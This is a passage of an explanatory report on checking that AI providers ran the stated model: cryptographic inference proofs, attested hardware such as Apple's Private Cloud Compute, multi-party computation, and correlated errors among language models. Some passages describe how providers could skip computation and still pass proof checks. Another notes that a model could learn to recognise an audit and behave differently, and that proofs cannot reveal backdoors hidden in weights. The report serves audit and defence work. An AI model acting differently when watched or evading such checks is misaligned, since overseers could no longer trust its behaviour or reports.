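This comes to 104 checks for σ = 0.5 and 685 for σ = 0.1. Song uses 105 and 691, which halves the allowed chance and probably leaves room for other errors in the proof. The prover takes a separate sample of this size for processing the prompt, for generating the reply and for choosing tokens, so the totals are 315 checks at σ = 0.5 and 2,073 at σ = 0.1. Song estimates that a proof at the lower threshold takes about 6.6 times as much work.

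Bad computation below the threshold may go undetected. Song's default is σ = 0.5, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response, or replace just under half of the tokens, and stay within what the proof allows. Cheating below the threshold can still be caught, because any bad operation that is sampled will fail its check. But if only 1% of the operations in one group are bad, 105 checks miss all of them about 35% of the time, so a provider that can retry would need about three attempts to pass.

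Song considers the default good enough against the ways providers are likely to save money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the computation bad, and so does compressing all the weights, as the system counts it. Changing a few words in a reply for political or commercial reasons would be harder to stop, and Song lists such small changes among the things the system doesn't protect against.

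A provider can also skip work in ways that pass the individual checks. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so a provider could leave out half of the layers and record zeros as their inputs. In Song's test, this saved 38% of the computation, but only about 0.01% of operations failed their checks. Song now counts an operation as bad if certain operations that feed into it are bad, which raises the bad share to the full 38%.

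A more elaborate version still works. A provider could avoid about 70% of the work of processing the prompt by zeroing the earlier part of a conversation above the sixth layer of an 80-layer model, and only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. Nobody has measured how much this would harm the answers. Song considers the method too exotic to be worth preventing, which seems a little optimistic given how much work it would save.

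The system is also still slow. Proving an answer from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. Sable takes about a fifth of that time for a model 50 times larger, although it does not hide the weights. The 450-second proof also used a weaker setting with 153 checks, which lets a cheat succeed about once in a million attempts and requires an outside source for the random seed. Song has yet to prove that this faster version of the software keeps the weights secret.

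Song reports that verification takes 10.1 milliseconds, but that figure comes from a test circuit with only 64 rows. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the paper lists 10.76 seconds of processor time, which is probably the time needed to check the proof.

### Proofs for regulators

A regulator may care more about a model's overall record than about any single answer. US banks must show supervisors that their lending models are sound and fair, which currently means handing over documents and sometimes the model and customer data. In *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), a bank instead proves a fairness statistic called the demographic-parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

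The team split 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022 into 32 batches, because summing them all in one proof caused numerical overflow. Each batch took less than four seconds to prove, and all 32 took about two minutes. The combined gap was within 0.0029 of the true figure for the full set of test data, which is accurate enough unless the bank is very close to the limit. The team also proved how well the model's predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes, which took about 15 seconds per batch.

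The bank must not choose which applications go into the sample. Uddin and colleagues propose using an unpredictable public number to select them, but their prototype uses a fixed, published one, so a bank could know the sample in advance. They also found that a placeholder code in the mortgage data was distorting the fairness statistic, which they noticed because the same code disrupted the proving software. They might have missed a less extreme error and still produced a valid proof. They have built proofs for two of the nine supervisory requirements they studied.

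Scaramuzza and colleagues designed a similar system for software audits under the European Union's AI Act. They conclude that full proofs best suit an auditor's one-off requests for evidence, while methods that need less computation suit a continuous stream of requests. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran differently during official tests. If every answer had to come with a proof for the audited model, a company couldn't switch to another model once the auditor left. But a proof would not expose a single model that had learned to recognise an audit, because the same committed model would run during the audit and afterwards.

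Regulators can't yet count on having cryptographic proofs that a stated model was run. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared 20 ways of governing deployed AI systems with evidence from four vendors. For 15 of them, some underlying technology was already in commercial production, though not necessarily reliable enough for regulation. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the model itself and is determined to cheat. Proofs of inference are still at an early stage. FlashProve is a prototype, and Attestable describes its results as alpha.

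### A valid proof can describe a bad model

Liao and colleagues' proof shows that a score came from the committed weights of a reward model. They explicitly do not claim to prove that the model is well trained, unbiased or aligned with human preferences. Like a perfect rerun of the Kenyan malaria simulations, the proof does not remove the model's faults, including any hidden backdoor in the weights.

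Anyone can download an open model's weights, recompute the commitment and run their own tests. If the weights are secret, a customer who checks two proofs learns that the same model gave both answers, but not whether the model is any good. To show that, someone has to test the model and publish the results with its commitment. If the company later changes the weights, even to fix a fault, the commitment changes too, and the old test results no longer automatically apply.

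A proof can also be genuine but belong to a different request. Liao and colleagues took a standard proof of a model's output and changed the details around it in six ways, such as attaching it to another request, and the proof still passed every time. Their own system rejected all six changes because its proof covers the identity of the request, the model, the settings and the checking software. That proof does not cover the initial conversion of text into numbers, so an auditor would have to check separately that the numbers match the text.

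The checking software could also be wrong. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure and to write one of its two verifiers. The other verifier, written in C++, is faster, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

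### When the mathematics weakens

Proof systems rely on different hardness assumptions. Sable and FlashProve depend mainly on hash functions, while zkLLM uses elliptic curves. Song needs an additional assumption about the hash function Poseidon2, because the proof has to describe the hashing itself in equations. Song calls this assumption heuristic, meaning there are good reasons to believe it but no proof.

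*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any system for proving that a stated model was run depends on one of them.

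Two days earlier, the US standards agency NIST had said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in its own standards. It was responding to separate results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published on 30 November, so its statement does not assess the weaknesses announced on 5 December.

If someone broke an assumption behind a proof system, they might be able to forge proofs for answers the model never gave. Providers could switch to another system and commit to their weights again, but proofs already in an auditor's files would be harder to replace. An old proof would still be good evidence if the auditor could show that it dated from before anyone knew of the weakness, but this may be difficult if the people who found the weakness kept it secret. Depending on how the system hides the weights, a break might also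 let someone extract information about them from proofs the provider handed out years earlier.

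## Checking secret models and data with attested hardware or divided computation

Producing a Sable proof takes more than 40 times as long as running the model, and the provider still sees the user's prompt. Attested hardware and divided computation can hide data even from the parties running the computation. Attested hardware adds little overhead, but the user has to trust the chip's maker. Divided computation splits the data among several parties so that none can read it alone. The user doesn't have to trust any one of them, but the parties usually have to exchange a lot of data.

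### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that runs language models this way on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Before a user's device sends a prompt, it and the server go through these steps:

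1. As the server starts, its chips hash the software they load. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The server creates a pair of keys inside the TEE. The private key never leaves it.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign a report of their measurements. The processor's report also covers the public key. An Intel service checks both reports and issues one signed token.
4. The user's device checks Intel's signature, compares the measurement with an approved value, and confirms that the public key it received is the one in the token.
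5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it.

Without the check on the public key, an intermediary could pass on a genuine token from an honest server, substitute its own key and read the prompt.

A model's owner can use the same steps to protect the weights. The owner sends the server an encrypted model and releases the decryption key only after the measurement matches the agreed software.

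A research institute could also run OpenMalaria in a TEE so that a health ministry could check that the approved version had produced the institute's figures. The approved program would have to sign hashes of its input and output files, because a measurement of the software doesn't cover the data it later processes.

### What confidential GPUs cost

In confidential mode, an Nvidia GPU blocks the rest of the machine from its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the CPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured an H100 with and without this mode. Their measurements show that it reduced throughput by 15.0% for one language model and 17.5% for a larger one. They report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided each difference by the confidential throughput instead of the ordinary throughput.

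*OpenPcc* reports that generation speed on an H100 fell by a median of only 3.78%, and the wait for the first token rose by a median of 6.73%. It used a different model, software and workload, which may explain the gap. Attestation took about two seconds, but a device can reuse the result for five minutes.

The lowest figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the vendor Confidential.ai. They tested Nvidia's newer B200 and measured a performance loss of 1–3% when serving models with carefully adjusted software, 30–40% with standard software, and 10–13% when training on eight GPUs.

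The GPU's arithmetic is hardly any slower in confidential mode. Much of the slowdown comes from the encrypted channel that carries commands from the CPU. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, sending one command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 3.45 without it. A test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. Bundling the commands cut this to 1.04 times. Bundling doesn't help with encrypted traffic between GPUs, which accounts for the slowdown in training.

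None of these measurements shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume that it does. Wang and colleagues switched off Secure Boot, a check on the software that loads at startup, and do not claim that their setup was fully secure.

### Public logs of approved software

Attestation lets a device check which software a server is running, but someone has to decide which software to approve. A company could approve a version that copies prompts and use it only for a few targeted people. A public log of approved software makes this harder to hide.

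The idea comes from Certificate Transparency. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the real website. In 2011, attackers obtained false certificates for Google and other sites from DigiNotar, a Dutch company, and used them to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates, and major browsers now reject new certificates that lack signed receipts from such logs. A company can still issue a false certificate, but the website's owner can find it by watching the logs.

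A log of this kind is a Merkle tree that only grows. Each time the operator adds entries, it publishes a new root. Anyone who kept an older root can ask for a consistency proof, a list of hashes showing that the new tree contains all the old entries in the same order. A few dozen hashes are enough even for a billion entries. The operator could still show one log to a targeted user and another to everyone else, so users and outside monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

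### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than a phone or laptop can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens to a request:

1. The phone sends it through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
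2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work among servers, offers the phone a small set of them.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation. It encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the public log.
4. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The load balancer handles requests without information about who sent them, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote login that staff could use to inspect them. They encrypt their storage with a random key that they discard at every restart.

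Outside researchers can inspect much of the software. Apple publishes the measurements of every production release in the log, and promises to publish the release itself within 90 days or when related software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Phones may therefore accept a version for weeks before any outsider has examined it. But Apple can't remove the log entry unnoticed, so researchers can later check that the published software matches it.

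Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual environment in which researchers can start a release of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) on their own Mac, modify it and run demonstration models. They can also read the source code of some important parts, and Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* disclosed a PCC flaw that had earned a researcher $150,000 and was found through the virtual environment. Attestation does not reveal such flaws, because faulty software passes if it is the published version.

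Researchers can't rebuild Apple's software from source and confirm that they get the same program, because, as *OpenPcc* points out, Apple has released only part of the code and build instructions. They often have to work out what the finished program does without seeing its source code.

Outsiders depend mostly on Apple to verify the original PCC hardware, since Apple designs the chips and certifies the servers' keys. Apple says it takes detailed images of the components before sealing each server, and that an independent observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre. Apple also commissioned an outside audit of its controls over the system that provisions the servers. *OpenPcc* objects that one company both runs the service and vouches for the hardware, so users who distrust Apple have no one else to rely on.

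Apple's expansion to other companies' hardware may partly answer this. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Parts that could leak user data if compromised must pass attestation based on chips from at least two independent makers. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines involved. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Google and Apple built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

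Apple alone still decides which software its devices will accept. It also said the new servers would get the full set of protections gradually over the summer, so early users had less protection than the complete design offers.

### Other private AI services

Google's Private AI Compute offers similar protection for its Gemini models, which run on Google's own chips. According to Google's technical brief, an outside auditor approved the design at launch, and Google plans to allow deeper independent checks later. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected parts, including the source code of one server, the relay that hides users' addresses and the transparency log. But *OpenPcc* notes that Google has published neither the source code nor the finished programs. Users therefore have to rely on reviewers like NCC Group for much of what researchers can check themselves in Apple's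 system.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced that Private AI Compute would keep a persistent memory for users across their devices. This is convenient, but it gives up an advantage of Apple's design. Apple's servers delete everything after each request, so an intruder can read only the requests that arrive during the break-in. Stored memories would give an intruder months of material if the encryption or key management failed.

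According to *OpenPcc*, Anthropic has published a high-level design for confidential inference but no code. *OpenPcc* is meant for organisations that want to run such a service on hardware they can buy. Anyone can rebuild its software and compare the measurement. Intel and Nvidia vouch for the chips, rather than the organisation running the service.

### What attestation asks users to trust

Anyone who obtained a chipmaker's signing keys could sign a statement for a machine that has no protection. Users also depend on server owners to install updates that fix flaws in the chips' firmware, and owners may be slow to do so. The prototype in *OpenPcc* accepts servers that Intel reports as out of date, perhaps because rejecting them would leave too few usable machines. A service handling medical records should probably be stricter.

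Attested hardware also needs physical security, because attacks by people with physical access to a server, such as TEE.fail in 2025, have broken attestation on widely used chips. Intel and AMD replied that their technology is not meant to stop such physical attacks. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk.

The weakness matters most when the user distrusts whoever has physical access to the machine. If a net manufacturer ran OpenMalaria on a server in its own office, the ministry should give the attestation little weight. A guarded data centre owned by a company with no stake in nets would be safer. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, and its hardware ledger and requirement for two independent makers would make an attack harder, though physical access would still be a risk.

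Attestation also relies on ordinary public-key cryptography. *OpenPcc*'s client uses it to check the token and to agree on a key for encrypting the prompt. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect these methods, someone who has recorded encrypted prompts might eventually be able to read them.

### Splitting a number into shares

Divided computation, which cryptographers call secure multi-party computation, doesn't need special chips. Suppose two clinics had 6 and 7 malaria deaths, and want a university, a charity and a ministry to add the figures without learning either one. Everyone uses only the last two digits of each number, so 206 becomes 6.

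The first clinic picks two random shares, 48 and 71, and chooses 87 as the third because the three add up to 206. The second clinic splits 7 in the same way. Each organisation gets one share from each clinic and adds its two shares together:

| | University | Charity | Ministry | Last two digits of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 48 | 71 | 87 | 6 |
| Second clinic | 25 | 90 | 92 | 7 |
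| Sum | 73 | 61 | 79 | 13 |

The organisations then publish their sums, which add up to 213. Only the last two digits count, so the answer is 13. Someone who sees only two of the first clinic's shares learns nothing about its figure, because every possible figure from 0 to 99 fits exactly one value of the third share.

The organisations didn't have to communicate until they published the result. Multiplying 6 by 7 takes more work. Each number is the sum of three shares, so the product has nine terms. The university can compute 48 × 25 alone, but 48 × 90 combines its share with one of the charity's. If the organisations simply exchanged shares, they would soon learn the secrets.

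The cryptographer Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991. The organisations start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. None of them knows a, b or c. To multiply the secrets x and y, they reveal only two differences:

d = x − a and e = y − b

These look random because a and b are random. Since x = a + d and y = b + e, the product is

xy = c + db + ea + de

For example, let a = 30 and b = 4, so that c = 120, or 20 in the last two digits. With x = 6 and y = 7, d is −24, or 76, and e is 3. The formula gives 20 + 76 × 4 + 3 × 30 + 76 × 3 = 642, or 42. Because d and e are now public, each organisation can compute its own share of the answer from its shares of a, b and c.

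To reveal d and e, each organisation must send two numbers to each of the others, which makes 12 numbers for one multiplication. Multiplying matrices is more efficient because the organisations can disguise a whole matrix at once. Even so, to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each organisation would have to send each of the others about 34 million numbers, or 268 megabytes at eight bytes per number. Someone also has to prepare the random numbers beforehand. A trusted outsider can do this, or the organisations can do it together using slower cryptography.

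Some operations in a neural network are harder still, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The organisations have to find out whether a number is negative without seeing it, which takes several rounds of messages. They must also finish each layer before starting the next. If generating one token took 1,000 rounds over a connection that delayed each round by 10 milliseconds, the delays alone would add ten seconds.

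### Parties that snoop and parties that cheat

Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the procedure correctly but tries to learn more than it should. In the clinic example, any two semi-honest organisations cannot learn the figures even by pooling everything they hold, as long as neither prepared the random numbers. If all three collude, they can read everything.

Some faster methods tolerate less collusion. One gives each organisation two of the three shares of every number. For each of the nine terms in a product, at least one organisation then holds both shares needed to compute it, so multiplication takes less communication. But any two organisations together hold all three shares and can read the secrets.

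A malicious party breaks the rules. If the charity added 5 to its sum, the published total would be 18 instead of 13, and nobody would notice. To prevent this, the organisations can also hold shares of a secret key k and of k times each number. A cheat who changed a number would have to guess k to produce the matching value of k times that number. In real systems, k is large enough to make guessing it practically impossible.

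With such checks, a single honest organisation can detect cheating even if all the others cheat. But it can't finish the computation without them, so cheaters can still stop everyone from getting an answer. In general, a procedure can guarantee a correct answer despite cheating only if more than half of the parties are honest.

Secret sharing also doesn't check the original data. If a clinic reports two deaths instead of six, the total will be wrong even if the organisations compute it correctly.

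### Training on data that stays with its owners

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their patient records. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own records and returns only the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts the next round. The changes can still reveal something about individual patients, so the hospitals may want to hide them too.

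Google researchers described a way to do this in 2017, called secure aggregation. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its change and the other subtracts. Suppose the changes to one weight are 2, 3 and 7. The first and second hospitals agree on 40, the first and third on 15, and the second and third on 22. They send the server:

First hospital: 2 + 40 + 15 = 57

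Second hospital: 3 − 40 + 22 = −15

Third hospital: 7 − 15 − 22 = −30

The random numbers cancel, leaving the correct total of 12. If one hospital loses its connection, the numbers no longer cancel. The hospitals therefore give one another shares of their secrets beforehand, so that the remaining hospitals can correct the total if enough of them stay connected.

Hiding individual changes makes it harder to find one meant to damage the model. The server receives only the total, so if the third hospital used 700 instead of 7, the server would get 705 and couldn't tell which hospital was responsible. IBM's endorsers, by contrast, could see a client's result and reject it if it was far from their own.

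Each hospital could supply a zero-knowledge proof that its change is within a limit. This would stop the change of 700 but not smaller, coordinated ones. Suppose each of 100 hospitals may send a change between −1 and 1, and the honest ones send 0.1. If ten dishonest hospitals send −1, the average becomes −0.01, and the model moves in the wrong direction.

Another possibility is to average the changes inside a TEE, where a program could compare individual changes and discard unusual ones without showing them to anyone. But a hospital with unusual patients may also send unusual changes, and its data may be especially useful for training the model.

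### Testing a secret model on secret data

A regulator may want to keep its test cases secret so that developers can't train on them, while a developer wants to keep its weights secret. If the evaluation runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), both sides can first inspect the program and agree on its measurement, a cryptographic hash of its code. Each side sends its files encrypted and releases the key only after attestation confirms that the TEE is running the agreed program. The program then publishes only the score.

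In practice, regulators often have much weaker evidence. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (2025), Morrison, a former health regulator who spent 17 years in the US federal government, says companies still send regulators their test reports as PDFs, sometimes containing screenshots. Morrison now works for EQTYLab, which sells software that produces signed records of a computation. In a demonstration with MindEye 2, an AI model that works with brain scans, an outside auditor could check test results without seeing the model or the data. EQTYLab's own figure for the extra computation is 10%.

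A developer can work out a test's answers from its scores if it may submit as many versions as it likes and learns the exact number of correct answers each time. It can change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, about 1,000 submissions would reveal all the answers. To make this harder, the regulator can limit the number of submissions or report only rough scores.

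Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the test. If neither side can see which cases the model got wrong, an incorrect label may count against the model for years. The two sides could avoid this by letting someone they both trust examine a sample of the failures.

### Current costs for language models

Running a language model on encrypted data is still extremely slow. *OpenPcc* cites THOR, a system that uses homomorphic encryption to compute on data without decrypting it. THOR generates about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 minutes.

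*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) gets much closer to ordinary speeds by having a powerful server do the large matrix multiplications while the user's computer does everything else. One mode only checks the server's work, and another also hides the user's data.

In Maverick's checking mode, the server sees the prompt and streams the results of its multiplications to the user. The user's computer checks them with a version of Freivalds' method that uses only a few combinations of the numbers. Because checking just a few entries could easily miss a single wrong one, Maverick first applies an error-correcting code, which spreads any mistake across many entries.

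With Maverick, a laptop received and checked 7–15 tokens per second from Llama 4, and a desktop with a GPU reached 24–33. Merbaum and colleagues say that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token from the same model after a prompt of 1,024 tokens. But FlashProve hides the weights, while Maverick works only if they are public.

In the reported tests, Maverick generated text 81 to 270 times faster than running Qwen3-32B on the user's own computer. Neither test computer had enough memory for Qwen3-32B, and the laptop needed almost an hour for a 128-token answer. The speedup would be much smaller for someone with a better computer.

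In the private mode, the user's computer adds a random mask to its data before sending it. Suppose the server must multiply the matrix [1 2; 3 4] by the secret numbers (5, 6). The user adds the mask (40, 17) and sends (45, 23). The server returns (91, 227). Multiplying the mask by the same matrix gives (74, 188), and subtracting this from the server's result leaves the correct answer, (17, 39).

Calculating the mask's contribution to the result would normally take as much computation as the original multiplication. Maverick avoids this by preparing a public table from the model's weights and building each mask so that the user can remove it by combining only a few of the table's columns. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the user's work took 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for doing the multiplication directly. Privacy depends on a mathematical assumption that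 masks built this way look random to the server, but the checks on the server's results don't need that assumption.

Maverick's private mode needs a round of messages for each multiplication, so it is practical only over a very fast connection. Merbaum and colleagues suggest using it inside a data centre, where one trusted GPU could pass most of the work to untrusted ones. In that setting, Maverick generated text from Qwen2.5-72B 10–12 times faster than MOSAIC, another recent system. That comparison leaves out the time Maverick spent preparing masks in advance but includes MOSAIC's. MOSAIC also hides the model from the untrusted GPUs, which Maverick can't do, but it doesn't check their results. With either system, a remote user would need some reason, such as attestation, to trust the GPU that hands out the work.

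## Combining independently built models

Building a second simulator independently can help reveal design errors in the first. If OpenMalaria's spraying settings are too weak, for example, a team that writes its own malaria simulator may choose different ones, and a gap between the two results would give a health ministry a reason to ask which is right. Rerunning OpenMalaria can't reveal such an error, and neither can a cryptographic proof or an ensemble test based on the same model.

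Comparing models doesn't replace rerunning them. Two honest teams can get different results for many reasons, so a difference is poor evidence that either of them lied. Agreement is reassuring only if the teams were unlikely to make the same mistake.

### How much ten models are worth

Suppose n models estimate the same quantity. Each model's error is zero on average and has variance s², and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they rise and fall together. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of s², one for each model, and n(n − 1) terms that average ρs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

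s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

With m fully independent models, the variance would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.68 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because that number can never exceed the reciprocal of the correlation, here 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Even at a correlation of 0.1, ten models are worth only about 5.3 independent ones.

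The formula can still overstate how reliable the combined estimate is. Correlation measures how the models' errors vary together around each model's average error, so it misses a bias that is the same in every case. If all ten models always overstate the benefit of nets by ten percentage points, so does their average. Estimating ρ also requires cases with known answers, and a ministry may have few field trials to use.

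### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming applies the same idea to ordinary software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together on one input in a million.

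*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million.

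Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Versions from both universities failed on the same inputs, so distance between the programmers did not prevent shared mistakes.

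Voting still helped a good deal. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three versions failed on about 40. But the published failure rates imply that a vote of three independent versions would have failed on only about one, so a buyer who assumed independence would have got a system that failed nearly 40 times as often as expected.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a prominent advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They objected that the programmers were students, the programming process was casual, the problem was small and the testing was inadequate. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their own study of six programs found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

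Knight and Leveson answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the 200 tests were in addition to the programmers' own testing, and that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Two different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent. The UCLA team had not published a test of independence.

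The most persuasive part of the reply is a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which also found that failures were not independent. Its development process was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. All these experiments used students, however, so they don't show whether experienced professionals would share fewer mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience and a student with none made faults that caused their programs to fail on the same inputs.

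Engineers can also use a second program to detect errors rather than to vote on the answer. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. This method works when there is a safe way to stop, but it misses mistakes that both programs share, as a quorum in volunteer computing does.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

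An organisation that wants a second opinion on a language model's answer can easily ask another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much such opinions differ, using the answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models to another. When two models were both wrong on a question in the first set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second set, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

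Models from the same company made more of the same mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is awkward for a verifier, who would want to use the best models available. It also affects the common practice of using one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and marked down more accurate models on questions where they were right and it was wrong.

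Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked at forecasts instead of exam questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models by then, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

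The correlations alone don't establish Spiro's conclusion that the models share the same failure modes. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose two forecasters who know nothing independently pick random probabilities with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the answers are yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's guesses add 0.04. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though they share no reasoning.

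Some of the models' shared error seems to have been avoidable. The Metaculus community had an average squared error of 0.084 on these questions, while the models' averages ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. The community may have had more recent news, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from shared bias. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

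Copies of a single model offer even less variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) built simulated markets in which language models bet on the answers to questions. In tests of four small models, the errors of separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, the value in the ten-model example above. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single copy. Across different models, the correlation fell to 0.40, which would make ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

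Part of the similarity comes from preference training, which teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In a model with 70 billion parameters, this step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. But it also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so avoiding such models for the sake of variety could do more harm than good. When Begin and colleagues made answers more random by raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.21 and accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. Asking the copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

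These figures may not apply to other tasks. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and models trained on similar text may be especially likely to share these misconceptions.

### Hard questions or shared habits

Models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose a test is half easy and half hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right. Within each half, their errors are independent. Both models are then wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Each model is wrong half the time, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on only 25% of the questions. The correlation between their errors is (0.41 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.64, nearly as high as for the copies in the betting experiment.

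*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that any measure of excessive agreement depends on a baseline like this. The researchers used data from the same two leaderboards as the 2025 study of correlated errors, which Garg also worked on, and estimated each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. On the smaller leaderboard, most of the unexplained correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative.

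That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the unexplained correlation nearly vanished. It came back as they added other companies' models, which got different questions wrong. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. On the larger leaderboard, they still found groups of models that seemed to reflect who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at, and concluded that some of the similarity there was real.

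The same criticism applies to the missile experiment, where the calculation for independent failures assumed that every input was equally hard. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may cause most programmers to make mistakes. They also argued that someone operating the system doesn't need to know why programs fail on the same input. That seems right when deciding how much to trust a vote, since three models that fail together on hard questions give false reassurance whatever the cause. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy. If the models fail because of similar training, adding one with different training might help. If the question is hard for every model, the money would be better spent on a field trial.

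### Climate models with common ancestors

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research centres around the world run the same experiments on their own climate models. The models differ because clouds and some other processes are too small for them to simulate directly. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* that there are usually several defensible ways to approximate such processes. Scientists often give every model equal weight, a practice known as model democracy.

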